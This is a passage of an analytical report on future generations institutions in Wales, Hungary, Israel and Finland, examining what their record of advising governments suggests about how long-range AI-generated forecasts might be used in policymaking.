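# Institutions for Future Generations as Evidence on How Governments Will Use Long-Range AI Forecasts

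## What these institutions are, and what they can show about AI forecasts

A future generations institution is a public body whose task is to bring the interests of people not yet born, or the distant future generally, into present decisions. Some are single officials, such as the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. Others are parliamentary committees, or councils that include employers, unions and environmental groups. The first four appeared in 1993, the year after the United Nations summit on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro. The political scientist Michael Rose searched the countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates as free and found 25 such bodies, 16 of which still existed (*Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, 2024).

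These bodies give governments long-horizon advice, meaning advice that rests on what may happen ten or more years ahead, and try to get them to act on it. Anyone who gave a government an AI-generated forecast about 2045 would face the same task. A forecast is AI-generated if an AI model produces its probability or value, with or without human editing. Accuracy is the obvious factor that could determine whether a government with a steady supply of such forecasts acted on them, and the older bodies offer a way to study other factors.

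### Why elected governments favour the near term

The usual explanation for short-term policy is the election cycle. Most governments face voters every three to five years, and Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* that this leads politicians to put immediate gains first. A sea wall or a pension reform has immediate costs, but its benefits may arrive after everyone who voted for it has left office. In a well-known study of American disaster spending, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, although a dollar spent on preparation saved about 15 dollars of later damage.

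It is less clear how much elections themselves are to blame for this. *Do voters' biases impede future-oriented policy-making?* (Cronert and Nyman, 2023) reports a survey answered by 3,925 Swedish local councillors. Few councillors in governing parties thought that shifting money between the short and the long term would win many votes. But they thought a government that adjusted its policies to get re-elected would be more likely to raise investment than to cut it. Municipal accounts from 1998 to 2018 fit that view, since investment rose as re-election became less certain.

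In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) asked more than 1,500 Canadian local politicians whether to patch a failing bridge for another ten years or spend five years building a new one that would last at least 60. The time left until the next election made no measurable difference to their answers. But support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points when the question stressed early pain in the form of detours, congestion and angry residents. Early pain also mattered to the Swedish councillors, who were asked about a power plant whose value exceeded its cost. On average they leaned against the plant if it required a temporary tax rise or spending cut, and were clearly more favourable if it only meant postponing tax cuts and new spending.

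Bridges and power plants are an easy test, though, because voters can see them being built and a politician may get some credit before they are finished. Precautions against a danger that may never arrive don't offer that early credit, so the next election probably has more influence on decisions about them. Canadian local incumbents also tend to keep their seats, which Sheffer and colleagues give as one possible reason why the election date had no effect.

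Some of the bias may come from what politicians believe about voters. In the Canadian survey, politicians who saw voters as short-sighted were 16 points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who saw them as far-sighted. Politicians may be too pessimistic about this. King's College London's *Politicians hold 'pessimistic view' of voters' capabilities* (2024) describes interviews with almost 1,000 politicians in several countries, who rated voters as more short-term than citizens themselves did. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises American research that found voters were more interested in preparedness than legislators typically assume. This need not contradict Healy and Malhotra, since people can favour preparation without basing their vote on it.

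Uncertainty is a further obstacle, and better prediction removes only part of it. A politician weighing a thirty-year policy does not know how outside conditions will change, whether successors will keep the policy going, or whether anyone will be able to see that it worked. When Cronert and Nyman asked councillors what mattered for major investments, they ranked wide support in the council and a low risk that the next government would revoke the decision above gains that voters would notice before the election. In *Governing for the long term*, the political scientist Alan Jacobs (2011) names electoral risk, prediction and institutional capacity as three hurdles that long-term policies have to clear. An excellent AI forecast would help with prediction, but it would do little about a tax rise that voters resent this year or an opposition that has promised to undo the policy.

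Future generations have the most at stake but cannot vote, lobby or protest. Averchenkova and colleagues add that nobody can be certain what they will want, or that they will agree among themselves. Ageing electorates put them at a further disadvantage. In Germany, more than 40 per cent of eligible voters are over 60, according to Rose and Hoffmann (2026) in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, a collection of fact sheets on institutions for future generations.

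### Forecasts, scenarios and foresight

A forecast is a statement of how likely a defined event or value is by a given date. An invented example is "there is a 20 per cent chance that British unemployment will exceed 8 per cent in December 2035." Early in 2036, anybody can look up the official figure and score the forecast.

A scenario is a description of one possible future, usually without a probability. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five so that departments can test their policies against them. In one, "Transformation Economy", AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030, many workers lose their jobs and most of the profits go overseas. The office attaches no likelihood to any of the five and expects the real future to include elements of each. This suits policy testing, but it also means that no one will be able to mark a scenario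 wrong, even after 2030.

Foresight is organised work on possible futures. Jonathan Boston, a New Zealand scholar of public policy, defines it more narrowly in Government Executive's *How Future Thinkers Can Revolutionize Strategic Planning* (2014), as producing knowledge of possible futures without predicting which will happen. Working offices have not separated foresight from prediction so strictly. Israel's commissioner used both Delphi forecasting, which pools expert judgements over several rounds, and backcasting, which starts from a desired future and looks for routes to it. A wider definition that includes trend analysis and forecasts is therefore more useful. Finland is the standard example of routine foresight. Once in each parliamentary term, its government presents a Report on the Future, which ministries and outside experts help to prepare, and parliament replies.

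Hardly any of the work that Rose and Hoffmann describe is forecasting in the strict sense. The offices produced legal opinions, position papers, recommendations and scenarios. Fiscal councils, by contrast, are independent public bodies that make or assess official budget and economic forecasts, and governments have had to deal with their numbers in public. They were not set up to represent future generations, but they belong among the cases because they are the existing institutions most like an official AI forecaster.

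### Authority as three observable steps

Authority is the degree to which those who decide hear advice, must answer it, and follow it. An observer can check each step.

Decision-makers hear advice when it reaches them while they can still change course, as when an adviser speaks to a committee before it votes. A report published a month after the vote comes too late. The second step needs a duty to respond, which is a rule that obliges a government or public body to answer publicly, though not to agree. To check for this step, one looks first for the rule and then for the replies.

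The third step, following the advice, is harder to establish. A government follows advice when it makes the decision the adviser urged and would not have made it anyway, but outsiders can seldom tell what it would have decided without the advice. The steps also need not come in order. For example, a minister can quietly adopt a recommendation that no rule required anyone to answer.

There are decent data on the first two steps. Rose coded the formal powers of all 25 bodies. All had some access to agenda setting, fewer than half had a role in formulating policy, and only Israel's commissioner had a role at the adoption stage. Just four had what Rose calls hard power, an instrument that prevents the government or parliament from simply ignoring them, such as a right to delay a bill or to receive a written justification when the government departs from a recommendation. Averchenkova and colleagues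 likewise find that most such institutions rely on advocacy, reporting and convening. But Rose's index measures formal capacity, so a body can score high even if the government responds to all its recommendations without changing any policy.

### The main cases

Rose and Hoffmann document the Welsh, Hungarian, Israeli and Finnish bodies. *Parliamentary Committees for the Future* (Aceituno, 2025) gives the founding years and current status of committees in other parliaments. The most recent source on Wales is *Senedd Cymru and Future Generations* (2026), a discussion paper by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales that refers to a call for a formal review of the Welsh legislation.

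| Case | Founded | Legal basis | Strongest power | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner | Act of 2015, first commissioner in 2016 | Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act | Public bodies must follow recommendations or give published reasons for refusing | Active, with a call for a formal review of the Act |
| Hungary: Ombudsman for Future Generations | Law of 2007, first holder in 2008 | Ombudsman Act, backed by a constitutional right to a healthy environment | Could suspend environmentally harmful administrative measures pending legal review | Lost independence in the 2011 reform, continues as a deputy commissioner |
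| Israel: Commissioner for Future Generations | 2001 | Amendment to the law on the Knesset, Israel's parliament | Could delay bills by taking time to prepare an opinion | Vacant after 2006, abolished in 2010 |
| Finland: Committee for the Future | 1993, permanent since 2000 | Parliament's rules of procedure | Can propose resolutions that bind the government if parliament passes them | Active |
| Other parliamentary future bodies | 2004 to 2022 | Varies by country | Mostly reports and advice | 12 active and 3 failed or disbanded as of July 2025 |
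| Fiscal councils (example: UK Office for Budget Responsibility) | 2010 in the UK | Act of Parliament of 2011 in the UK | Makes the official budget forecasts in the UK | Active |

### Why the older bodies are evidence, and how far

A minister who receives an AI model's probability for an outcome in 2045 is in roughly the same position as a member of the Knesset who received the commissioner's opinion about pensions. The outcome is decades away. Acting on the advice means spending money or losing votes now, while not acting does the minister very little harm. Before the minister leaves office, nobody will be able to show whether the adviser was right. Replacing a lawyer or a committee with a model changes none of this directly. But the comparison may fail on whether officials have grounds to trust the adviser, because a model's scores on questions that resolve within months could give them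 reason to trust it on questions that take decades.

The evidence still comes from only a few institutions. Cordonier Segger, Szabó and Harrington (2021) note in *A Comparative Analysis of Model Institutions* that the UN Secretary-General named eight institutions as models in 2013. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, a study aimed at British reform, draws its lessons from Singapore, Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland and Wales. The same few cases recur across studies, so several studies that agree may only be interpreting the same evidence from Hungary and Israel.

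The size of the sample also varies by source. *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2024) counts eight parliamentary future committees and two related research institutes. Aceituno counts at least 14 committees or equivalent bodies in operation and lists 17 past and present. Only two of those 17, the Finnish committee and the Israeli commission, are among Rose's 25, because Rose required a strong link to future generations and enough documents in English, French or German.

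These institutions are also not randomly distributed across countries. They cluster in Europe, and to Rose's knowledge the United States, Australia, Italy, Spain and Poland have never had one at national level. Countries that create such a body were presumably already more inclined to plan ahead, and that inclination may explain both the institution and any far-sighted decisions that follow.

Rose's most striking result rests on six cases. The two bodies with the greatest formal capacity are gone, and so are the four with the least, which suggests that both extremes put a body at risk. But one of the four weak bodies, an earlier Welsh commissioner, was a stopgap replaced by a stronger office, which is hardly a failure. Hungary's ombudsman, one of the two strong bodies, lost independence after one coalition won a two-thirds majority in 2010. If that coalition had won a few fewer seats, the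 office might have survived, and the risk from high capacity would look doubtful. Cases like these can show how an arrangement came to work or fail, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it will.

Even in the best-studied case, influence is hard to isolate. Finnish ministries run both the government's foresight work and its ordinary policy preparation, so Koskimaa and Raunio cannot cleanly separate the committee's effect from that of the wider foresight network, or the network's effect from that of everyday policymaking. Their evidence includes 18 interviews, mainly with people who served on the committee, worked for it or dealt with it as senior officials. These people might be expected to think well of the committee, but Koskimaa and Raunio still judge its direct effects on policy to have been "selective at best".

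## Wales: a legal duty to consider the future, with few means of enforcement

Wales has its own parliament, the Senedd, and its own government, which runs health, schools, transport and much else. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 puts a legal duty to consider the future on 55 public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, every council and health board, the fire authorities and the National Library of Wales. Most future generations institutions are instead a single office or committee that tries to influence everybody else. A commissioner advises the 55 Welsh bodies and an auditor examines them, but neither can overrule their decisions or impose fines.

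### How the Act works

*The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing from the Senedd's research service, describes what public bodies must do under the Act. They all start from the same seven goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, and with a vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language. Each body then writes its own "well-being objectives", which must contribute as much as possible to all seven goals. It publishes them with a statement of how it will pay for them and when it expects to meet them. It must then act on the objectives and report its progress every year.

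The Act also lists five "ways of working" that a body must take into account. It must balance short-term needs against long-term ones, try to prevent problems from arising or getting worse, and consider how its objectives affect the goals and the work of other bodies. It must also collaborate and involve people who have an interest in the outcome.

Public bodies have a lot of freedom, because they choose their own objectives and the goals are so broad that almost any policy serves one of them. Ministers set 50 national indicators to measure progress towards the goals, but public bodies need not use them to monitor themselves. Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General for Wales, raised this with the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, whose *Fit for the Future?* (2026) is the fullest review of the Act's first ten years. Derek Walker, the current Future Generations Commissioner, told the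 committee that progress towards the objectives was impossible to assess without a common framework.

Thirteen local public services boards each bring together the councils, health board, fire authority and environmental regulator of an area to write a joint well-being plan. The boards cannot hold money or employ staff. Denbighshire council told the committee that the boards therefore had little influence over decisions, which were generally made by other bodies that had funding.

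Ministers appoint the Commissioner for seven years after consulting a Senedd committee. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Walker's term runs until 2030. The Commissioner promotes the Act, advises public bodies and monitors whether they are meeting their objectives. The Auditor General must examine each body at least once between elections to check whether it followed the five ways of working when it set its objectives and took steps to meet them. Crompton, the Auditor General, wants a wider remit because in practice his staff mostly examine how bodies set their objectives.

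Several of the Act's main deadlines depend on Senedd elections, the latest of which was in May 2026.

| Deadline | Who | What they must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Within 6 months after an election | Welsh ministers | The government's well-being objectives |
| Within 12 months after an election | Welsh ministers | Future Trends Report |
| In the 12 months before an election | Commissioner | Future generations report, with advice to public bodies |
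| In the 12 months before an election | Auditor General | Report on the examinations of public bodies |

The Future Trends Report is the part of the system closest to long-range forecasting. Ministers must set out in it the likely economic, social, environmental and cultural trends in Wales. They have published two, in 2017 and 2021. The Commissioner must take account of the report when writing the future generations report, and public services boards must refer to it when assessing the state of their area.

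Ministers themselves, however, must publish their objectives six months before the trends report is due. After the 2016 election, they published their objectives in November and the first trends report in 2017. The report may still have influenced the objectives when ministers revised them in autumn 2017, but by then they would have had to reopen priorities they had already announced. Putting AI-generated forecasts into the Future Trends Report would not solve this timing problem, however accurate the forecasts were.

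The Commissioner and the Auditor General have the opposite problem, because their reports come out when a government has a year or less left. In April 2025 Crompton asked ministers for a timetable for evaluating the Act. They accepted this "in principle", but replied that they could not commit a future government and would not decide anything until after the election. Walker planned to ask the new government for a fresh reply to his 2025 recommendations by 1 November 2026, about 18 months after he made them.

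### Section 20 reviews

Section 20 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* gives the Commissioner their strongest power, which is to review how far a public body is protecting the ability of future generations to meet their needs. The body must take part and supply evidence. The Commissioner can then recommend a course of action, and the body must respond.

After a section 20 review, a public body must respond to the Commissioner's recommendations, but it can refuse to follow them if it publishes its reasons. That exception explains why accounts of the duty seem to conflict. Minnis writes that public bodies "must take all reasonable steps" to follow the recommendations, and the official notes on the law, *Sections 20 to 22*, refer to a "duty to follow recommendations", while Walker told the committee that bodies are "not required to deliver" on them.

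Howe carried out the first two reviews. According to Wales247, one in 2020 examined how nine public bodies were spending £6.3 billion a year on procurement, and Howe concluded that they were often not using the money in the interests of future generations. The other examined how the Welsh Government itself applied the Act. Howe's office held more than 40 evidence sessions with ministers, civil servants and others, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 review 2022*.

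People disagree about what the Commissioner's reviews achieved. In a written answer to the Senedd (2026), Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible for the Act, called the Commissioner's work "a leading contributory factor" in a 2023 duty on socially responsible procurement. She also wrote that the second review "directly resulted" in an internal reform programme, the Continuous Learning and Improvement Plan. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee that it was unclear whether the reviews had led to any change.

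Hutt had an obvious interest in a favourable answer, but the claim about the second review is specific and quite believable, since a government has little reason to write a plan for applying its own law better unless somebody has pointed out that it is applying it badly. However, a new plan is a change in procedure and doesn't show that a budget or a building project turned out differently. Howe also told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a body act. If so, a count of completed reviews understates the effect of the review power, though Howe had a stake in the matter too.

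The power is harder to use because a review costs extra and the Commissioner's office can no longer save for one. It used to build up reserves for the years in which it planned a review, but a change in accounting rules means it can no longer hold them. The Commissioner now depends on ministers for the money, even though a review may examine the ministers themselves, as it did in 2022. The committee called the situation "unacceptable" and asked for a solution before the Senedd dissolved in April 2026.

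Walker announced a third review in July 2026. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) describes it as an examination of how ministers and public bodies plan and deliver energy policy. Walker intended to consult over the summer and announce its formal focus in October. In December, probably before the review had produced any recommendations, ministers published the Welsh Government's *National Energy Strategy* (2026), with aims for 2040. The review can still be useful because the government plans to spend the next year working out how to deliver the strategy. But Walker will find it easier to influence delivery than to change the direction ministers have just chosen.

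### What changed in ten years

The Commissioner's office has a budget of about £1.6 million a year. Calvin Jones, an economist who gave evidence to the committee, compared this with the almost £30 billion the Welsh public sector spends, which works out at about £1 in every £19,000. With so little money, the office can advise a public body closely on only a few matters and can't check most decisions.

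Both official reports from 2025 found that the Act had changed how people in public bodies talked and planned more than it had changed results. Walker's *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) made 50 recommendations. He found strong support for the Act among public servants, but told the BBC he was "frustrated at progress" (*Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*). Crompton concluded that the Act was influencing longer-term planning and some day-to-day decisions, but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". He found that some bodies had given it little or no explicit thought, and that the health system in particular still had progress to make.

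The Senedd committee reached much the same view in March 2026. It found good practice in some areas but judged that the rhetoric around the Act too often went further than any change citizens could see. In evidence to the committee, Peter Davies, a former sustainable development commissioner, described bodies that meet the Act's requirements through a separate process and leave their operational planning unchanged. Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University cited evidence that public bodies had made only simple changes, or none, to how they involve the public.

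National statistics are a poor guide to whether the Act works. In the 2025 figures, some environmental measures had improved and some pay gaps had narrowed, but healthy life expectancy had fallen and poverty persisted. The pandemic, Brexit and the rise in living costs happened in the same decade, and several witnesses, including Howe, said it was hard to prove that any policy came from the Act. It is also hard to attribute the failures to the Act, since poverty might have been worse without it.

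The replies to the 2025 recommendations are more informative, because they show what public bodies did when asked for something specific. *Cymru Can*, a July 2026 briefing from the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, reports that 50 public bodies had replied. They had adopted 22 per cent of the recommendations and accepted another 30 per cent. All 13 public services boards were working on climate risk assessments, up from about half before the report. The boards may have had other reasons to start, and the figures come from the office that made the recommendations, but this is fairly good evidence that advice can get a well-defined task done without sanctions.

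According to the briefing, many more recommendations have been "accepted in principle", meaning that bodies are actively working on them. That interpretation is generous, because ministers accepted in principle that they should set budgets for several years at a time, but added that the timing of UK budgets and elections severely limited their ability to do so. Such a reply meets a duty to respond but commits the government to very little.

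Awareness of the Act is high among professionals but low among everybody else. In a survey of the Commissioner's stakeholders, nearly 80 per cent said they understood it at least fairly well. The committee consulted nearly 350 members of the public and found that few knew much about the Act, although they welcomed its aims once these were explained. Building Communities Trust, which supports local groups, reported that many of these groups also had little or no awareness of it.

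This matters more in Wales than it would in a system with a strong regulator. If nobody can punish a public body for ignoring the long term, pressure has to come from voters, journalists and local campaigners. Walker similarly told the committee that people need to know what public bodies should be delivering in order to hold them to account.

### Why ministers refused to protect money for prevention

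Of the ways of working, prevention puts the most direct pressure on budgets, because the money has to come from services that people use now. Walker recommended that the government ring-fence funding for prevention, so that bodies could spend it on nothing else, and increase the amount over time. Crompton asked ministers to look for other ways to encourage such spending as well, such as finding out how much bodies already spend on prevention and what it achieves, building it into the budget process, protecting it locally and learning from places outside Wales.

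The government rejected both recommendations. It argued that ring-fencing makes it harder for institutions to manage their budgets. Councils had repeatedly asked ministers to move money into their general grant so that they could decide what their area needed. The government also argued that prevention should influence every decision, so isolating the money for it would be difficult and might undermine the broader approach. Ministers also wanted to balance prevention against services that people need now.

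The argument about local control has some force. A council with a fixed sum for prevention might have to close a service that people depend on this year, and it probably knows better than ministers which choice is worse. The argument about isolating the money is weaker. If prevention is part of everything and nobody measures it, nobody can tell when it is shrinking. The Welsh Sports Association told the committee that bodies under short-term financial pressure too often cut services that do long-term good but that the law doesn't require. 32 public bodies have since committed to mapping their preventive spending, so they presumably think a rough estimate is possible.

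The committee rejected the argument about isolating the money. It also noticed that Crompton had not demanded ring-fencing and had left open the option of giving bodies more freedom over their budgets, so the government had refused his recommendation largely for reasons that applied to Walker's. Because ministers had to defend their refusal in public, the committee could point out this mismatch and ask the next government to reconsider, but the policy did not change.

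### The M4 relief road

The decision that supporters of the Act can most plausibly claim as a success is First Minister Mark Drakeford's cancellation of the M4 relief road in June 2019. The Welsh Government had planned the road, known as the Black Route, to relieve severe congestion at the Brynglas Tunnels in Newport. It would have run to the south, across the Gwent Levels, an area with several protected wildlife sites. According to Nation.Cymru's *Renewed calls for M4 relief road as FM pledges 'roads based' solution*, the inspector at the public inquiry had concluded that the road was in the public interest and that opponents had overstated the environmental objections.

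Howe welcomed the cancellation as a "brave decision" and recalled having warned that the Black Route was a short-term, 20th-century solution that did not support the Act's ambitions (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019). The Commissioner had given clear advice while ministers could still change course, and the First Minister did what the advice recommended. It is unclear whether Drakeford would have cancelled the road without it.

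It would be surprising if the advice had been decisive.

Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) records that Drakeford gave "very significant weight" to the harm to the Gwent Levels, and Nation.Cymru's *Gridlock fears after minister takes M4 relief road 'off the table'* also mentions the rising cost. Both would have counted against the road even without the Act. Friends of the Earth had already challenged the plans in court in 2015, without success. The inspector backed the road while the Act was in force, so the law did not dictate the answer. The Commissioner probably played a smaller part, by giving a First Minister who was inclined to reject an inspector's conclusion an official ally and a statute to cite.

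Events in 2026 make a large effect seem even less likely. Plaid Cymru, which had backed the cancellation, came to power after the May election under Rhun ap Iorwerth, who favoured a "roads-based" solution. A minister soon ruled out the relief road itself. But on 6 October the deputy transport minister, Mark Hooper, announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport, according to Nation.Cymru's *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4* (2026). *In search of the least best solution* (Ames, 2026) quotes a BBC report that the options could include a new motorway or bigger tunnels. An earlier review for the government had left out tolls and road charging because ministers were not pursuing them.

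Walker had urged the government that same morning not to "take Wales backwards", as Price (2026) reports in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*. A public warning a few hours before an announcement is unlikely to stop it, though Walker may have advised ministers privately before then. Two weeks later the Labour party, which had cancelled the road in 2019, tabled a motion calling the government's M4 plans "inadequate". Groves (2026) describes the criticism that followed in *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing*.

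Changes in the parties' positions better explain why ministers cancelled one road in 2019 and began studying others in 2026. The duty can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both years. The study may still end without a new motorway, and Drakeford's decision has already kept the Gwent Levels free of one for seven years.

### The Act in court

Campaigners have also tried to use the Act directly against public bodies. Wales Environment Link, Climate Cymru and the Pembrokeshire Coast National Park told the committee that nobody had yet succeeded. Food Sense Wales cited failed attempts to challenge planning decisions about fast-food outlets. Because the Commissioner has no power to start a case, these failures are better evidence about the legal duty than about the Commissioner's influence.

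The usual route would be judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body made its decision lawfully. Caer Smyth of Cardiff University told the committee that at least two duties in the Act looked suitable for this: the duty to take account of the five ways of working and the duty to take account of ministers' guidance. Both duties concern procedure, so a council that never considered the long term might lose and have to decide again, but it would probably win if it had considered the long term and recorded this before choosing the short-term option.

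That leaves little room for a legal challenge, but Smyth pointed out that courts have long reviewed similar duties in environmental law, including those on environmental impact assessments. The lack of a successful case so far may therefore be partly due to which cases people brought and how they argued them. Hutt, for the government, called the lack of legally enforceable rights an "intentional policy choice", because the Act was meant to promote better decision-making.

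The committee wants the next government to consider letting the Commissioner bring legal challenges against decisions that are contrary to the Act's principles and goals. Howe had suggested a more limited right to apply to the courts when a body fails to meet the requirements of a section 20 review. Howe's version looks easier for a court to handle, because it is much easier to establish whether a body has answered a recommendation and given its reasons than whether a decision is contrary to the goals. To rule on the M4 relief road under the committee's version, a judge would have had to weigh the goal of a prosperous Wales against that of a resilient one, and judges tend to leave such choices to ministers.

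### Persuasion or sanctions

Those who gave evidence were "fairly evenly split" on enforcement. Jane Davidson, the former minister who first promoted the Act, supported the present model, as did Howe and Crompton. They thought the Act should change the culture of public bodies, and that stronger enforcement was the wrong way to do it. The Welsh NHS Confederation and officials from Public Health Wales and Natural Resources Wales worried that tougher rules would replace collaboration with mere compliance. This worry has some merit, because a health board that expects a lawsuit has good reason to hide its difficulties from the Commissioner, who then can't help with them. Two researchers also cited the abolition of Israel's more powerful commissioner as a warning.

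Critics complained that the Act "lacks teeth". The Welsh Local Government Association saw no obvious tool in the Act for testing whether a policy advances the goals, and no consequence if it does not. Wales Environment Link accepted that advice and guidance had been right for the first few years, while bodies were getting used to their duties, but thought that this period was over. Climate Cymru argued that implementing the Act is often a "tick-box" exercise. If so, the warning that sanctions would produce box-ticking is much weaker, because box-ticking already happens without them.

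Self-interest does not fully explain the split. Several defenders of the present system represent bodies that would face the sanctions, but the critics included Denbighshire council, which has the same duties, and the association that represents Welsh councils.

Wales already has a commissioner with stronger powers, the Welsh Language Commissioner, who can set legal standards and check whether organisations meet them. Walker's deputy described the Future Generations Commissioner as a "promoter", the weakest of three types. Giving that commissioner similar powers would achieve little unless ministers also made the duties more precise. "Contribute to a more resilient Wales" is much harder to enforce than a language standard, which can require something definite, such as answering a letter in Welsh.

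Besides the right to bring legal challenges, the committee proposed that the Senedd, rather than ministers, should appoint and fund the Commissioner. It hopes the law will change by early 2029, in time for Walker's successor. This proposal concerns the Commissioner's candour more than sanctions. An adviser whose budget depends on ministers has a reason to go easy on them, even if they never threaten to cut it.

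### The government elected in 2026

Plaid Cymru's manifesto promised to review the Act and to work with the Commissioner so that it delivers "meaningful, measurable change". Walker's first recommendation in 2025 had been such a review. This suggests that a report published a year before an election can at least reach the people writing manifestos, though Crompton and the Senedd committee had also asked for a review, so the promise can't be attributed to Walker alone.

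Before the new ministers took office, an academic, Adrian Kay, had outlined how to evaluate the Act, and officials were looking at options and costs. The previous government had not considered whether to strengthen the Commissioner's powers. The committee wants draft findings from a new review by June 2027 and any changes in force before the 2030 election. In July 2026 Walker was still looking forward to working with ministers on the review.

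Walker has also suggested that the Senedd set up a committee for the future. In a discussion paper from May 2026, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales proposed that the committee examine bills and spending for their long-term effects and monitor how the Act is working, including the Future Trends Report. Ministers must publish the next report by May 2027.

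## Hungary and Israel: strong powers, and offices that did not last

Hungary and Israel both created offices with powers close to those that critics of the Welsh Act want. Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations could suspend official decisions and take public authorities to court. Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations could delay a bill by asking for time to study it. Each office had only one commissioner. Hungary's parliament merged the office into a larger one after less than four years, and Israel's parliament let the post lapse after five.

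Opponents of tougher enforcement, including two researchers who gave evidence in Wales, treat the Israeli case as a warning that strong powers provoke abolition. The Hungarian case is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because commissioners with quite different powers lost their independence on the same day.

### How Hungary got a commissioner

Campaigners and lawyers did most of the early work toward Hungary's office for future generations. A preliminary draft of the country's 1995 environmental law included a green ombudsman, an independent official to investigate environmental complaints, but the final law did not. The campaign group Protect the Future then ran an unofficial version, collecting complaints from around the country until 2006. In 2001 the group drafted a bill with two legal experts, and two members of parliament introduced it without success. The fullest account of these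 years is in the *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010), which covers the office's first year or so.

One of the two experts was László Sólyom, who had led the Constitutional Court when it ruled in 1994 that the state may not let the environment deteriorate. He became President of Hungary in 2005 and supported the idea in that role. After talks in 2006 and 2007, all five parties in parliament agreed on a law, which passed almost unanimously at the end of 2007.

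Support was not as deep as that vote suggests. Baranyai, a member of the new office's staff, stated in the presentation *Novel institutions relating to sustainable development in Hungary* (2008) that no deliberate government policy lay behind it. A candidate needed two-thirds of parliament, and three votes failed before May 2008, when members elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer whom Sólyom had nominated.

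Parliament had also narrowed the role the campaigners proposed. They had wanted a commissioner for a wide range of rights, including social and children's rights, who would oversee companies and private individuals. Baranyai described the result as an environmental ombudsman whose powers mostly concerned state bodies.

### What the commissioner could do

Fülöp's office opened in December 2008 with 35 staff. Anyone could complain to it, but complainants normally had to try every other official appeal first and could not already have gone to court. Fülöp could open investigations on his own initiative. He commented on draft laws, could speak in parliament, and could ask the Constitutional Court to strike down a law.

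His recommendations were not binding, but he could suspend an official decision if waiting to do so might cause irreversible damage. He could also call on any person or organisation to stop illegal pollution, and ask a court to halt the activity if the reply was inadequate. He could join or start environmental lawsuits, and in the period covered by his first report he joined four and started one.

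By the end of 2009 the office had received 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and completed 97. It had found improprieties 26 times. In roughly half of the cases, the authorities accepted Fülöp's arguments and changed their decisions.

That rate is much higher than in Wales, where public bodies had adopted 22 per cent of the Commissioner's 2025 recommendations by July 2026, but the two figures aren't really comparable. Fülöp was usually telling an authority that a particular decision was unlawful, while the Welsh recommendations ask for broad changes in how public bodies work. Both figures also come from the offices themselves.

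### The radar on Tubes hill

Fülöp's clearest success concerned a military radar station planned for Tubes, a hill near the city of Pécs. Complaints about it were already arriving in October 2008, when the office was still hiring. The site lay within the protective zone for the groundwater that supplied the city's 160,000 inhabitants with drinking water.

Fülöp's investigation found that the plan conflicted in many respects with the requirements for such a site. The Budapest Metropolitan Court nevertheless ruled that a special law on military construction took precedence over the rules protecting water sources. Fülöp asked the Supreme Court for an extraordinary review, and the court annulled the construction licence. The military could have applied for another licence, but the defence minister announced that the radar would not go on Tubes.

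Residents had protested for years and the dispute had already been through the courts, so Fülöp did not win this alone. Still, a court had ruled for the military, and a commissioner who could only make recommendations would probably have had to stop there. However, this is the wrong kind of case for judging long-horizon advice. Fülöp won because the licence conflicted with existing rules. A forecast of what the radar might do to the water supply by 2050 would have helped him in court only if some rule had made that future harm relevant.

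### Persuasion in parliament

Fülöp had no power to stop a law, so his influence on legislation depended on allies. When the agriculture ministry failed to send him its forestry bill, for example, he used his right to speak in parliament to give his opinion during the debate. Members of the environment committee used his arguments to propose amendments, and the bill gained several guarantees on public participation.

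He was less successful in opposing a bill that let authorities excuse operators from pumping used thermal water back underground. The environment committee backed his objections unanimously and Sólyom vetoed the bill, but parliament passed it anyway.

Ministers could also refuse to cooperate. When Fülöp investigated how the government was using its income from selling emission rights, the minister in charge of the Prime Minister's Office withheld documents despite repeated requests. Fülöp considered this a breach of the law on ombudsmen. The government also ignored most of his recommendations on the state budget, which included phasing out subsidies for heavily polluting activities.

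Budgets and energy policy probably matter more to people in 2050 than most of the complaints the office handled, which were often about local building plans, noise and smells. Fülöp had a climate programme, with a national "carbon budget" for 2000 to 2049, but he had few ways to make ministers act on it. His strongest powers worked best against a single harmful decision, but long-term neglect often involves no such decision.

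Fülöp defended the local focus in *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (Lotherington, 2016). He argued that local communities know their environmental problems best and can filter out short-sighted economic interests, and that people today have a stronger responsibility for the near future than for later periods. This approach is reasonable for an environmental ombudsman's office, but it means that the Hungarian record contains little evidence about advice on the distant future.

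### What changed on 1 January 2012

In April 2010 Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, and its Christian Democrat ally won two-thirds of the seats in parliament. They wrote a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, which took effect on 1 January 2012. Until then, Hungary had separate commissioners for civil rights, data protection, minorities and future generations. The new system had a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, with one deputy for minorities and another for future generations. A new authority took over data protection.

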